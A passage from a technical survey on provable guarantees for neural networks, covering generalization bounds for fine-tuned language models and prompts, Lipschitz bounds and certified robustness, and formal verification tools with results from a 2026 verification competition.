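To get a small enough $L$, Zhu and colleagues first trained a "teacher" with ordinary LoRA, whose update is far too large for a useful bound. They then trained a "student" with only 16 adjustable numbers at each of 249 places in the network, 3,984 in total. The student wrote its own answers and learned from the teacher's probabilities for every token, which provide much more information than a single right-or-wrong verdict at the end. Finally, they rounded each adjustable number to one of five levels. Only the student's update counts toward $L$, however much computation went into finding it. Without the teacher, the bounds were 15% lower on average.

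For mathematics there were 456,285 prompts, and the penalty for having only a finite sample of them was 7 to 8 percentage points. Ignoring the small terms and solving for the description length gives

$$L \approx \frac{2m\varepsilon^2}{\ln 2},$$

which is about 6,500 bits for a penalty $\varepsilon$ of 0.07 and 8,400 bits for 0.08. The allowance is therefore about a kilobyte, and the actual update took 7,726 bits. It is remarkable that so small a change to a 4-billion-parameter model can carry most of the benefit of training: the students kept 84–97% of their teachers' accuracy.

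The guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 points above the untuned model's accuracy and 6 to 11 points below the student's. The 51-point gap was on a task of writing database queries, where the untuned model scored only about 5%. Answers on that task counted only if the model put them between the required tags, so some of the guaranteed improvement may be better formatting.

A held-out test would have given a better bound. To save computation, Zhu and colleagues measured training accuracy on a random sample of 4,096 prompts, which adds 2.2 points to the penalty. If they had kept those prompts, less than 1% of the mathematics set, out of training, the only penalty would have been about 2.2 points. The bound would also have applied to the teacher, which was 6 to 11 points more accurate than the student in most domains. Their own theorem for fresh data supports this, since it has no description-length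 term.

The guarantee may also have a gap, because the proof requires the starting model to be independent of the training prompts. Many of the prompts came from public collections released in 2024 and 2025, and Qwen3.5 came out in February 2026, so the starting model may already have trained on some of them. If so, the measured accuracy could be too high, and the kilobyte would not account for everything the model had learned from those prompts. The bounds of Lotfi and colleagues avoid this problem because they either start from random weights or count every weight in the model.

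### Optimized prompts

A developer can also adapt a model without changing its weights, by searching for a good prompt. The prompt is then the hypothesis, and a language model provides the prior. The penalty depends on $\ln(1/P)$, where $P$ is the probability that the language model assigns to the text of the prompt, so the penalty is small for short, natural prompts.

*Prompts Generalize with Low Data* tested this on hate-speech detection with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and 150–300 labeled examples. The prompt "Is this hate speech?" had the best bound. Given a hand-written description of the task, the language model assigned this prompt a negative log-probability of 17.4 nats, or about 25 bits. The prompt's error bound was 46.8% at 90% confidence, and its test error was 11.2%. The bound is barely below the 50% error rate of a coin flip, and the paper acknowledges that it may not be low enough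 to be useful. If 150 fresh examples had shown the same error rate as the test, the exact binomial upper limit on the error would have been about 15%.

The penalty may have helped the search. Searching for accuracy alone produced a 30-word prompt with a complexity of 83 nats and an error bound of 163%. It had a lower training error than the prompt found with the penalty (8.7% against 13.1%) but a higher test error (14.1% against 11.2%). The difference in test error is within the margin of error, so the evidence is weak.

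More data makes the bounds much tighter. In earlier work that the paper describes, Akinwande and colleagues used around 10,000 examples to optimize prompts for an image classifier and got bounds within a few points of the test error. A penalty of 25 bits is tiny at that scale, and the method seems well suited to any task with thousands of labeled examples. Each bound covers one prompt used with one model, so it has to be recalculated when the provider updates the model.

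### Counting features

*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* bases its complexity measure on the model's internal activity. A second network, called a sparse autoencoder, represents this activity as a combination of a few features from a learned dictionary. If the model works almost as well with only $P$ of the dictionary's $m$ features, the complexity penalty can depend on the number of ways to choose $P$ features from $m$ instead of on the model's parameters. The bound is the sum of this penalty, the loss of the restricted model, and the difference in loss between the restricted and original models.

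The bound for Gemma-2B was 13.6 bits, 4.4 bits better than random guessing. The bound for GPT-2 was 14.8 bits, only 0.8 bits better. The measured losses were about 6.4 bits for Gemma-2B and 7.4 bits for GPT-2. These losses are also high for such models, partly because the test used sequences of only 32 tokens and partly because it used a smoothing weight of 0.5. Smoothing with that weight can add one bit to the loss on each token.

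Much of the looseness is avoidable. The paper estimates the logarithm of the number of ways to choose $P$ features from $m$ as $P\ln(em/P)$, which is accurate only when $P$ is a small fraction of $m$. For Gemma-2B, $P$ was 16,001 and $m$ was 16,384. Choosing which features to keep is the same as choosing which 383 to drop, so the exact logarithm is about 1,800, while the paper's formula gives about 16,400. Using the exact value would cut the penalty from 6.5 bits to 2.2 and lower the bound to about 9.3 bits.

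Those counts also undermine the explanation, because if the model needs 98% of the dictionary, the bound does not show that it relies on a small set of features. Keeping the whole dictionary would remove the penalty for choosing a subset of it. The bound would then be an ordinary held-out test, since the model and the dictionary were fixed before the 70,000 test sequences were drawn, and Hoeffding's inequality would add only about 0.1 bits to the model's measured loss. The paper acknowledges that this would be tighter but justifies its own bound as a way to connect generalization to the model's internal structure.

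### From loss and accuracy to behavior

A bound of 3.8 nats on the loss guarantees that the model gives the actual next token a probability of at least about 2%, taking the geometric mean over tokens. That is far better than a blind guess of 1 in 50,000, but it tells us very little about what the model will write. Even a perfectly tight bound would not help much, because the model with the lowest possible loss matches the distribution of human text exactly, so it would produce insults, scams and bad medical advice about as often as its training text does.

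Averages over tokens also hide rare events. Suppose one document in a million has the worst possible loss, 18.9 bits on every token. This adds about 0.00002 bits to the average, far less than the slack in any of these bounds.

The loss also measures predictions about text that people wrote, whereas a deployed model continues from its own earlier words. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that a bound on the quality of generated text may be more relevant. The LLaMA2 results show that prediction loss and the quality of generated text can differ widely. The chat versions, which Meta tuned for conversation, had worse bounds than the originals because that tuning made them worse at predicting ordinary text.

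The bounds of Zhu and colleagues on task accuracy are closer to behavior because they cover complete answers that the model wrote. They still cover only the checker's verdict on new prompts from the training distribution, so a program that passes its unit tests by a trick counts as correct. For database queries, they guarantee an accuracy of roughly 56%, but they don't distinguish a wrong query that returns nothing from one that deletes a table.

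The theorem would accept a different score, such as 1 for a harmless answer and 0 for a harmful one, if a program could tell them apart, but the penalty is large. Suppose a developer wants to show that a model with a 7,726-bit update gives harmful answers to at most 1 in 10,000 prompts. Even with the more favorable formula for models that make no mistakes in training, the developer would need about 54 million training prompts without a single harmful answer, compared with 30,000 fresh prompts.

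## Lipschitz constants of neural networks

Generalization bounds do not rule out failures on deliberately chosen inputs. A Lipschitz constant covers those inputs too, but researchers usually cannot compute it exactly for a deep network, so they use upper bounds. If an upper bound is ten times the true constant, every certified radius computed from it is a tenth of what the true constant would give.

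### The product bound

Suppose one function has a Lipschitz constant of $a$, and a second function, applied to its output, has a constant of $b$. Two inputs a distance $r$ apart give outputs at most $ar$ apart after the first function and at most $abr$ apart after the second. The constant of the combination is therefore at most $ab$. For a network $F$ with weight matrices $W_1,\dots,W_K$, whose activation functions have a constant of at most 1, this gives

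$$\mathrm{Lip}(F) \le \prod_{k=1}^{K}\|W_k\|_2,$$

where the spectral norm $\|W_k\|_2$ is the most that layer $k$ can stretch any vector. The most common activation function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and has a constant of 1. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, point out that some earlier papers used 1 for the sigmoid function as well, although its constant is ¼. A bound with that value is still true, but over ten sigmoid layers it is about a million times higher than it needs to be.

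Szegedy and colleagues, who coined the term "adversarial examples" for inputs with imperceptible changes that make a model err, used the product bound in 2014 to try to explain these failures. They treated an image classifier as a chain of layers and bounded each layer separately. Brau and colleagues report that the bounds were particularly large, which would allow a tiny change to grow into a big one. This explanation was plausible but unproven, since the true constant can be far below the product.

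A network with two inputs, two hidden ReLU units and two outputs shows how far. Let its weight matrices be

$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix}10 & 0\\ 0 & 0.1\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_2 = \begin{pmatrix}0.1 & 0\\ 0 & 10\end{pmatrix}.$$

A two-layer ReLU network can have a true Lipschitz constant of 1 and a product bound of 100. In one such network, each layer has a spectral norm of 10, but the second layer reverses the first layer's scaling by shrinking the direction that the first stretches and stretching the direction that the first shrinks. The network therefore only replaces negative inputs with zero. Ten copies in a row still compute the same function, but their product bound is $10^{20}$.

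### Why the exact constant is hard to compute

A ReLU unit is either on and passes its input through, or off and returns zero. As long as no unit switches, the network is linear, and its Lipschitz constant is the spectral norm of a single matrix. The constant of the whole network is the largest of these norms over all the on/off patterns that some input can produce. A hundred units have $2^{100}$ (about $10^{30}$) conceivable patterns, and it is not obvious which can occur.

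The function $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ is just $x$, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. If both units could be active at once, the slope would be 2, but $x$ and $-x$ cannot both be positive. In a large network, ruling out such combinations is a hard search problem. Virmaux and Scaman proved in 2018 that computing the exact constant is NP-hard, so researchers look for upper bounds that are tighter than the product of the layers' constants and still practical to compute.

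### Semidefinite programs and local estimates

One such method, LipSDP, came from Fazlyab and colleagues in 2019. Compare two inputs to the network, and let $\Delta v_i$ be the resulting difference in the input of unit $i$ and $\Delta\phi_i$ the difference in its output. For a ReLU unit, $\Delta\phi_i$ always lies between 0 and $\Delta v_i$, so $\Delta\phi_i(\Delta v_i - \Delta\phi_i)$ is never negative. Now suppose that some non-negative multipliers $\lambda_i$ satisfy

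$$L^2\|\Delta x\|^2 - \|\Delta y\|^2 \;\ge\; \sum_i \lambda_i\,\Delta\phi_i(\Delta v_i - \Delta\phi_i)$$

for all possible differences, where $\Delta x$ and $\Delta y$ are the changes in the network's input and output. The right-hand side is at least 0, so $\|\Delta y\| \le L\|\Delta x\|$, and $L$ is a valid bound. Both sides are quadratic, so checking the inequality amounts to checking that a certain matrix has no negative eigenvalues. Finding the multipliers that give the smallest $L$ is a *semidefinite program*, a kind of optimization problem for which good solvers exist.

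On the two-layer example, this method gives exactly 1, with multipliers of 0.02 and 200. A version that needs less computation uses one multiplier for the whole layer, and its best bound on the same example is about 50. Neither version helps with $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, where both give 2, because they let each unit switch independently of the others.

Local estimates can fix this by covering only a region around one input. If every $x$ in the region is positive, the first unit is always on and the second always off, so the bound drops to 1. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) applies this idea layer by layer. It bounds how far each unit's input can move within the region, which narrows the possible slopes of its activation function, and uses these slopes in the program for the next layer. Solving many small programs is also faster than solving one big one. For a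 network with 25 layers of 60 units, LipSDP took seven minutes on a laptop and the local method took 36 seconds.

The table shows their results for untrained networks with random weights and 40 units per layer. The local bounds cover a region of radius 1.

| Layers | Product bound | LipSDP | Local bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 24.3 | 3.8 | 4.6 |
| 10 | 81.7 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| 15 | 1,209 | 3.9 | 6.2 |
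| 20 | 5,187 | 3.2 | 0.17 |
| 25 | 24,404 | 2.1 | 1.3 |

The improvement over the product is about sixfold for five layers and more than 10,000-fold for 25. The local bound is sometimes higher than the LipSDP bound, even though it applies to fewer inputs, because solving the layers one at a time loses some precision.

Lipschitz bounds are much lower over smaller regions. For a random network with 30 layers of 128 units, the product bound was 31 billion, while the local bound was 1.8 million for a radius of 5 and 0.009 for a radius of 1/25. At a radius of 1/3,125, the local bound was 0.0015, which matches the steepness of the network at the center of the region. The true constant for the region cannot be lower than this steepness, so the bound is tight at that radius.

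### From a constant to a certified radius

A classifier with several classes has a vector of scores, one per class. Let $y$ be the predicted class and $j$ any other class. The difference $F_y - F_j$ is the dot product of the score vector with a vector that has 1 in position $y$, −1 in position $j$ and 0 elsewhere. The length of that second vector is $\sqrt2$. If the scores have a Lipschitz constant of at most $L$, an input change of length $r$ moves the score vector by at most $Lr$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, it therefore changes the difference by at most $\sqrt2\,Lr$. The answer stays the same as long as this is less than the margin $M(x)$, so the certified radius is

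$$r(x) = \frac{M(x)}{\sqrt2\,L}.$$

Xu and Sivaranjani tested this certificate on a handwritten-digit classifier with three hidden layers of 128 units, trained with a penalty on steep changes in its output. The product bound was 236. The local bounds, computed around each of 20 test images, were about 60 within radius 1/2 and between 5.5 and 9.7 within radius 1/256.

A local bound holds only inside its region, so the smallest region doesn't give the largest certificate. For the first test image, which had a margin of about 0.97, the product bound certifies a radius of 0.0029. A region of radius 1/32 gives a constant of 47.5 and a certified radius of 0.0145. In a region of radius 1/64, the constant falls to 34.9 and the formula gives 0.0197, but the certified radius is capped at the region's own radius, 0.0156. With the best region for each image, the mean certified radius was 0.0122, which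 is 6.14 times the product bound's mean of 0.0020.

Even after the sixfold gain, the radius is smaller than a change of 4 out of 255 gray levels in a single pixel. A standard attack with changes of length 0.5, about 40 times the new radius, succeeded on about 4% of test images, which suggests that most of the remaining gap between the radius and the size of successful attacks comes from the bound being loose.

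### Why a better estimate is not enough

Even a perfect estimate of the Lipschitz constant cannot certify a radius larger than the distance to the nearest input that the network classifies differently, and in an ordinary network that distance is often tiny. Brau and colleagues plotted the margin of a standard network, ResNet-56, around one CIFAR-10 photograph. The margin was 10.2 at the photograph but fell to 0 within a distance of about 0.07. The network's constant must therefore be at least 100, and no method could certify a radius above 0.07 for this image. A network built to have a constant of 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same image.

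Dividing all the scores by $L$ gives any network a Lipschitz constant of 1 but leaves the certified radius unchanged, because it also divides the margin by $L$. A useful certificate requires a large margin relative to the constant. Ordinary training doesn't encourage this, because it optimizes for correct answers on the training images, not across a wide zone around them.

### Building and training 1-Lipschitz networks

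Designers of *1-Lipschitz* networks, which have a constant of at most 1, mostly use orthogonal weight matrices. A square matrix $W$ is orthogonal if $W^\top W = I$. It then preserves the length of every vector, so no direction gets stretched more than another, and the mismatch between layers in the two-layer example cannot arise. Brau and colleagues describe three ways to keep the weights orthogonal during training:

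- **A penalty on $\|W^\top W - I\|_F^2$.** This is simple, but the weights end up only approximately orthogonal, so it does not strictly enforce the constant.
- **A formula that always gives an orthogonal matrix.** One example is $W = \exp(\theta - \theta^\top)$ for an unrestricted matrix $\theta$. Writing $A$ for $\theta - \theta^\top$, we have $A^\top = -A$, so $W^\top W = \exp(-A)\exp(A) = I$.
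- **Training steps that stay within the set of orthogonal matrices.** Each step multiplies $W$ by another orthogonal matrix that is close to the identity.

The network also has to be trained for large margins. A typical loss for a target radius $r$ is $\sqrt2\,Lr$ minus the margin of the correct class, or 0 if that is negative. An example stops contributing to this loss once the network classifies it correctly with a certified radius of at least $r$. Raising $r$ produces larger certified radii but lowers accuracy on unaltered images.

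*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled this approach to 2 billion parameters. Earlier designs used much of their computation to keep the layers orthogonal. LipNeXt uses the third method with an approximation to the matrix exponential that takes little computation, and corrects the accumulated error once per pass through the data.

LipNeXt also uses no convolutions, the sliding filters that most image networks use to combine neighboring pixels. Hu and colleagues proved that, if images wrap around at the edges, a convolution on a single channel preserves all distances only if its filter has exactly one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter only shifts the image and possibly flips its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts a quarter of its channels by one pixel, in four different directions, and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices. Its activation function takes the absolute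 value of three quarters of the channels and leaves the rest unchanged.

The table compares LipNeXt with earlier Lipschitz networks on ImageNet. Each cell gives the accuracy on unaltered images, followed by the certified robust accuracy at the stated radius. Hu and colleagues trained separate LipNeXt models for the two radii.

| Model | Parameters | Radius 36/255 | Radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 45.6% / 35.0% | 18.8% / 14.2% |
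| BRONet | 86 million | 49.3% / 37.6% | Not reported |
| BRONet, with extra generated images | 86 million | 52.3% / 40.7% | Not reported |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 55.9% / 40.3% | 40.2% / 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0% / 41.2% | 41.0% / 22.4% |

LipNeXt greatly improves certified accuracy at a radius of 1. At 36/255, or about 0.14, it is only half a percentage point above BRONet trained with extra images, which has less than a twentieth of the parameters. Most of the gain at that smaller radius is in accuracy on unaltered images.

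These guarantees still come with a large loss of accuracy. The ordinary ImageNet networks that Than and Phan tested classified 70–88% of new photographs correctly. The larger LipNeXt model is 13 to 31 percentage points less accurate with a guarantee at a radius of 0.14, and 29 to 47 points less accurate with one at a radius of 1, where it can certify a correct answer for fewer than a quarter of the images. However, the guarantee is certain and takes a single run of the model, compared with thousands for randomized smoothing.

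The gap is much smaller on CIFAR-10. With 512 million parameters and extra training images from an image generator, LipNeXt reached 92.7% accuracy on unaltered images, close to the 94.2% of the standard network in the experiments of Bazinet and colleagues. Its certified robust accuracy was 81.7% at 36/255 and 55.8% at 108/255. Without the extra images, larger models began to lose certified accuracy at the larger radii. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement that doubling the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5% to certified accuracy, which suggests that more data will keep helping, but that each similar gain will require doubling the data again.

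### Why attention has no global constant

Language models depend on *attention*, in which each token's output is a weighted average over all the tokens in the text. For a matrix $X$ with one row per token, dot-product attention computes

$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{XW_QW_K^\top X^\top}{\sqrt d}\right)XW_V,$$

where softmax turns each row of scores into weights that add up to 1, $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ are learned matrices, and $d$ is a fixed dimension. The input appears twice inside the softmax, so the larger the tokens are, the faster the weights can change.

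Dot-product self-attention has no single Lipschitz constant that holds for all inputs, as an example with three one-dimensional tokens shows. The tokens are at 0, $t$ and $-t$, and $d$ and all the learned weights are 1. The first token gives equal weight to all three, so its output is 0. If it moves slightly away from 0, the attention weights shift toward one of the distant tokens, and its output changes at a rate of $(1 + 2t^2)/3$. This rate is 67 for $t = 10$ and 6,667 for $t = 100$, and it has no upper bound because $t$ can be arbitrarily large.

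Transformers usually keep token vectors at a standard size with layer normalization, but layer normalization has no global Lipschitz constant either, because it greatly magnifies small differences when a token's coordinates are nearly equal.

A bound can still hold near a particular input. Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, proved that the local constant at $X$ is at most

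$$\|W_V\|_2\Big(\|P\|_2 + 2\,\|X\|_2^2\,\|A\|_2\,\max_i\big\|\mathrm{diag}(p_i) - p_i^\top p_i\big\|_2\Big).$$

Here $A = W_QW_K^\top/\sqrt d$, and $P$ is the matrix of attention weights, with rows $p_i$. The last factor is at most ½. It is close to 0 when a token gives almost all its weight to one token or spreads it evenly over very many, so attention is least stable between these two extremes.

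For tokens at 0, 10 and −10, the true local constant is about 67 and this formula gives 134. Luo and colleagues review two other bounds, which use only the size of the tokens and weights. One, by Castin and colleagues, grows with the square root of the number of tokens and gives 625 here, although it also covers every other set of tokens whose norms are at most 10. The other grows with the square of the number of tokens and gives 4,800. All of these bounds are for a single layer. In a deep model, the slack multiplies from layer to layer, and each layer's bound has to hold for every output the earlier layers could produce.

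### Transformers with an enforced constant

Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, tried to build a limit on the Lipschitz constant into a language model. They removed layer normalization, divided the attention scores by $d$ instead of $\sqrt d$, and capped the norm of every weight matrix after each training step. An ordinary residual connection adds a block's input to its output, which can double the constant even if the block has a constant of 1. They replaced this sum with a weighted average, which avoids the doubling.

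"Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants" reports results for a transformer with 145 million parameters trained on internet text. With a Lipschitz constant below 10, the model predicted 21.2% of next tokens correctly, compared with 39.4% for the unconstrained baseline. Matching the baseline required relaxing the caps on the weight norms until the upper bound on the constant reached $10^{264}$, and training on four times as much text. An intermediate model reached 36.5% with a bound of $10^{110}$. On Shakespeare's writing, a much easier test, a small transformer did well with a constant below 2.

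A margin of 10 and a constant of $10^{264}$ certify a radius of roughly $10^{-263}$. This radius is positive, so the bound is technically non-vacuous, but it is far too small for 32-bit arithmetic to distinguish from zero. The true constant is probably much lower. Newhouse and colleagues ran the model on 393,000 tokens and found no internal value above 160, compared with 148,480 in the baseline. The model therefore operates far from the worst case that the bound allows. They calculated the bound layer by layer and left tighter methods to future work.

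Even the constant of 10 guarantees little about text. It limits the effect of small shifts in token vectors, but someone who edits a prompt replaces whole tokens. In this model, replacing one token can move its vector by up to 2 on Newhouse and colleagues' scale, so the scores could shift by up to 20. Brau and colleagues describe one attempt to measure distance in text edits instead, which gives the certified radius as a number of insertions, deletions and replacements. As of October 2026, they knew of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

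## Proofs about a fixed network

A Lipschitz constant describes a whole network with one number. A *verifier* is a program that checks a narrower claim, using every weight in the network. Given a trained network, a set of inputs and a property that the outputs should have, it tries to determine whether the property holds for every input in the set. For an image classifier, the set is usually a box around one photograph, containing every image whose color values each differ from the photograph's by at most ε, and the property is that the label stays the same.

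A verifier is *sound* if everything it certifies is true. It is *complete* if, given enough time, it always finds either a proof or a counterexample, meaning an input in the set that breaks the property. An incomplete verifier can also stop without an answer, in which case the user learns nothing about the network.

### Complete verification

Most of a ReLU network consists of weighted sums, which linear programming handles easily. The ReLU units are harder because each can be on or off. As *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) explains, each unit adds two cases to consider, so the number of combinations can grow exponentially with the number of units.

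*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced a solver that postpones these choices. It extends the simplex method, a classic algorithm for linear programs. The main idea, as *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) describes it, is to let a ReLU unit's input and output be temporarily inconsistent and repair the inconsistencies along the way. The solver splits a unit into its two cases only when repairs are not enough. According to *DeepSafe* (2017), it can often disregard many of the units altogether. Reluplex handled networks about ten times larger than earlier methods could.

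Katz and colleagues also proved that the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks. A benchmark in Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, shows why by turning logic puzzles into networks. For the clause "*a* or *b* or not *c*", with inputs of 0 and 1 standing for false and true, the unit $\mathrm{ReLU}(c - a - b)$ outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. For each variable, $x - \mathrm{ReLU}(2x-1)$ is 0 at 0 and 1 and positive in between, so requiring it to be 0 rules out intermediate values. Some input makes all these quantities 0 exactly when some assignment makes every clause true. A verifier that was fast on all networks would therefore also solve all such puzzles quickly, which no known algorithm can do.

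The theorem is about the worst case. In the 2026 competition, four tools solved all 100 of these puzzles, which had up to 100 variables.

### Intervals and linear relaxations

Incomplete verifiers avoid the case analysis by bounding the output. The simplest method, *interval propagation*, carries a lower and an upper limit for every unit from layer to layer. It is very fast and can be very loose. Consider the difference of two identical units,

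$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x), \qquad -1 \le x \le 1.$$

The true output is always 0. Each unit ranges from 0 to 1, so interval arithmetic gives their difference a range from 0 − 1 = −1 to 1 − 0 = 1. The intervals do not record that both units have the same input.

A *linear relaxation* keeps that connection by bounding each unit with straight lines in $x$. If the unit's input lies between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$, then

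$$\alpha x \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(x) \;\le\; \frac{u(x-l)}{u-l}$$

for any slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. On the range from −1 to 1, the upper line is $(x+1)/2$. Using it for the first unit and the lower line for the second gives

$$f(x) \le \frac{x+1}{2} - \alpha x,$$

which equals ½ for every $x$ if $\alpha = ½$. By symmetry, the output lies between −½ and ½, half the width of the interval bound.

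In a deep network, the CROWN method applies these lines backward from the output. At each layer it replaces every unit with its upper or lower line, depending on the sign of the unit's weight, until the bound is a linear function of the network's input. A linear function is easy to maximize over a box, because each coordinate can be set to whichever end of its range gives the larger value. A refinement, α-CROWN, uses gradient ascent to choose the slopes of the lines.

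No choice of slopes can improve on ½ in the example. At $x = 0$, the lines allow each unit to output anything from 0 to ½, so the relaxed problem includes the case where the first unit outputs ½ and the second 0. The upper line and the two lower lines with slopes 0 and 1 form a triangle, which is the smallest convex region that contains the graph of a ReLU unit. Any method that relaxes each unit separately to a convex region therefore has the same limit. Salman and colleagues named this limit the convex relaxation barrier in 2019. They used more than 22 CPU-years to compute the best bounds such methods can give on networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and these were not much better than those from fast approximations.

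Relaxing several units together gets past the barrier, which more computing power alone does not do. The two units in the example always have equal outputs, and a relaxation that includes this fact gives exactly 0. Current tools add such joint constraints, known as cutting planes, where they seem most useful.

### Branch and bound

The other way past the barrier is to split the problem into cases. If $x$ is at most 0, both units output 0, and if $x$ is at least 0, both output $x$. The linear bound is exactly 0 in each case, so a single split settles the example.

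*Branch and bound* repeats this step. The verifier first computes a bound for the whole box. If the bound does not prove the property, the verifier picks a unit that could be either on or off, splits the box into those two cases and bounds each one. It drops every piece on which it has proved the property and splits the rest again, while a separate search looks for counterexamples. The method is complete for ReLU networks because the network is linear on any piece where no unit can switch. With *k* undecided units there can be up to $2^k$ pieces, so tight bounds are very important because they let the verifier drop pieces sooner.

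Splitting the input range helps interval arithmetic less. For $x$ between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic still puts the difference between −1 and 1. Getting within 0.001 of the true value, 0, requires pieces of width 0.001, and no finite number of pieces gives exactly 0.

How hard a network is to verify depends partly on how its weights express the function it computes. Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen built a program, ReluSplitter, that rewrites a network so that it computes the same outputs but has more units that can switch. This makes a property of the network harder to prove without changing whether it is true.

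### Aircraft collision avoidance

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The prototype has 45 networks, each with 300 ReLU units and about 13,000 parameters. Each network's five inputs describe the position, heading and speed of two aircraft relative to each other. Its five outputs are scores for possible advisories, and the system chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

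Ten properties specify what the networks should do. One requires that the network never choose "clear of conflict", the advisory to do nothing, when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. This requirement is precise and uses physical quantities, and a proof of it covers every encounter within the stated ranges, whereas an image classifier's certificate covers only imperceptible variants of one photograph.

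Four of the properties apply to all 45 networks and six to a single network each, which makes 186 problems. In the original work, verification took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, with a limit of 116 seconds per problem, three tools solved all 186. They proved the property in 139 cases and found a counterexample in 47. The winning tool needed about two seconds for a typical proof.

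A proof and a counterexample can both guide a decision. The proof rules out a specified kind of bad advice, and the counterexample is a particular encounter that an engineer can examine. Testing cannot replace the proof, because even a grid with 100 values for each of the five inputs, or 10 billion points, leaves gaps. A random sample can bound only the average failure rate.

Two other benchmarks in the competition also have broad properties and few inputs (two to six). One tests whether a safety condition for a controller holds everywhere in a bounded set of states, and the other concerns the stability of a simulated drone. The best tools solved all 92 problems in these benchmarks, 74 with proofs and 18 with counterexamples.

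### The 2026 competition

The competition's main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 problems, and 13 tools took part. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear relaxation with branch and bound on a graphics processor. It solved 3,164 problems (94%), 1,982 by proof and 1,182 by counterexample. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. A team at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code.

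One easy benchmark supplied almost a third of the problems. Without it, the winner's share is 91%. The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on ten of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Inputs that can vary | Parameters | Proved | Violated | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 100% |
| Sentence classifiers | 30 | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 100% |
| Malware classifiers | About 4,000 | 0.1–1.5 million | 121 | 29 | 100% |
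| Small image classifiers (CORA) | 784 or 3,072 | 0.6–1.1 million | 25 | 127 | 84.4% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 3,072 | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 80.0% |
| TinyImageNet photographs | 9,408 | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 88.5% |
| Traffic signs | 2,700–12,000 | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 80.0% |
| Hard cases from certified training | 3,072 or more | Not given | 27 | 11 | 63.3% |
| Vision transformers | 3,072 | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 61.5% |
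| VGG16 | Up to 150,528 | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 100% |

These percentages measure how many problems the tool could decide, not how robust the networks are. On the traffic-sign networks, every answer was a counterexample, so no tool proved any property. Benchmark designers also choose which problems to include, and for CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet they left out the images that a basic linear relaxation can already verify.

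The vision transformers are the networks in the competition most similar to language models. One has two layers and the other three, and the larger has less than a thousandth of the parameters of the smallest GPT-2. Their designers made them narrow and replaced layer normalization with a version that is easier to analyze. Each color value may change by at most 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary digital image. The networks classify only about 60% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. The designers dropped images that an attack could make the networks misclassify or that a simple relaxation could verify, and α,β-CROWN proved 61.5% of the remaining cases within the limit of 100 seconds each.

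Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 of these cases, at about a second each. This is weak evidence that the transformers are easy to verify, because the benchmark's designers had removed nearly all images with known counterexamples, so a false "proved" would probably go unnoticed. The designers warn that the benchmark may not reveal unsound tools. The organizers penalized ACT for ten answers on other benchmarks.

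VGG16, an image classifier for ImageNet, has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the transformers, yet α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties. The properties range from allowing changes to a single pixel to allowing changes to all 150,528 color values. Fifteen proofs took less than half a minute each, and the other three took about 18 minutes each. When only a few pixels can change, most units cannot switch, so few need splitting. A large parameter count is therefore no obstacle in itself, but 18 chosen cases do not show how often VGG16 withstands small changes in general.

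Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a proof depends on the verifier being free of bugs, including rounding errors, which affect every tool that uses ordinary computer arithmetic. When two tools disagreed, the organizers sided with a valid counterexample if there was one. If no tool finds a counterexample, a false proof can go undetected. One benchmark therefore contains hidden counterexamples that standard attacks tend to miss. NeuralSAT received eight penalties on it and α,β-CROWN received one. A longer-term goal, according to Ladner and colleagues, is to have proofs that a separate program could check.

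### Training networks to be verifiable

Ordinary training lowers the loss on the training images. *Certified training* instead lowers an upper limit on the loss over a box around each image. It usually computes this limit with intervals because they need little computation. The trained weights must then keep the intervals narrow through every layer, which excludes many functions that would classify well, including those in which large terms cancel, as with the two identical units.

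Konstantin Kaulen trained six image classifiers with a recent method that balances this loss against the loss on images altered by an attack. He then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, for up to 1,000 seconds each. The table gives the certified robust accuracy for the stated change to every color value.

| Data and allowed change | Network | Accuracy | Certified robust accuracy | Undecided |
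|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
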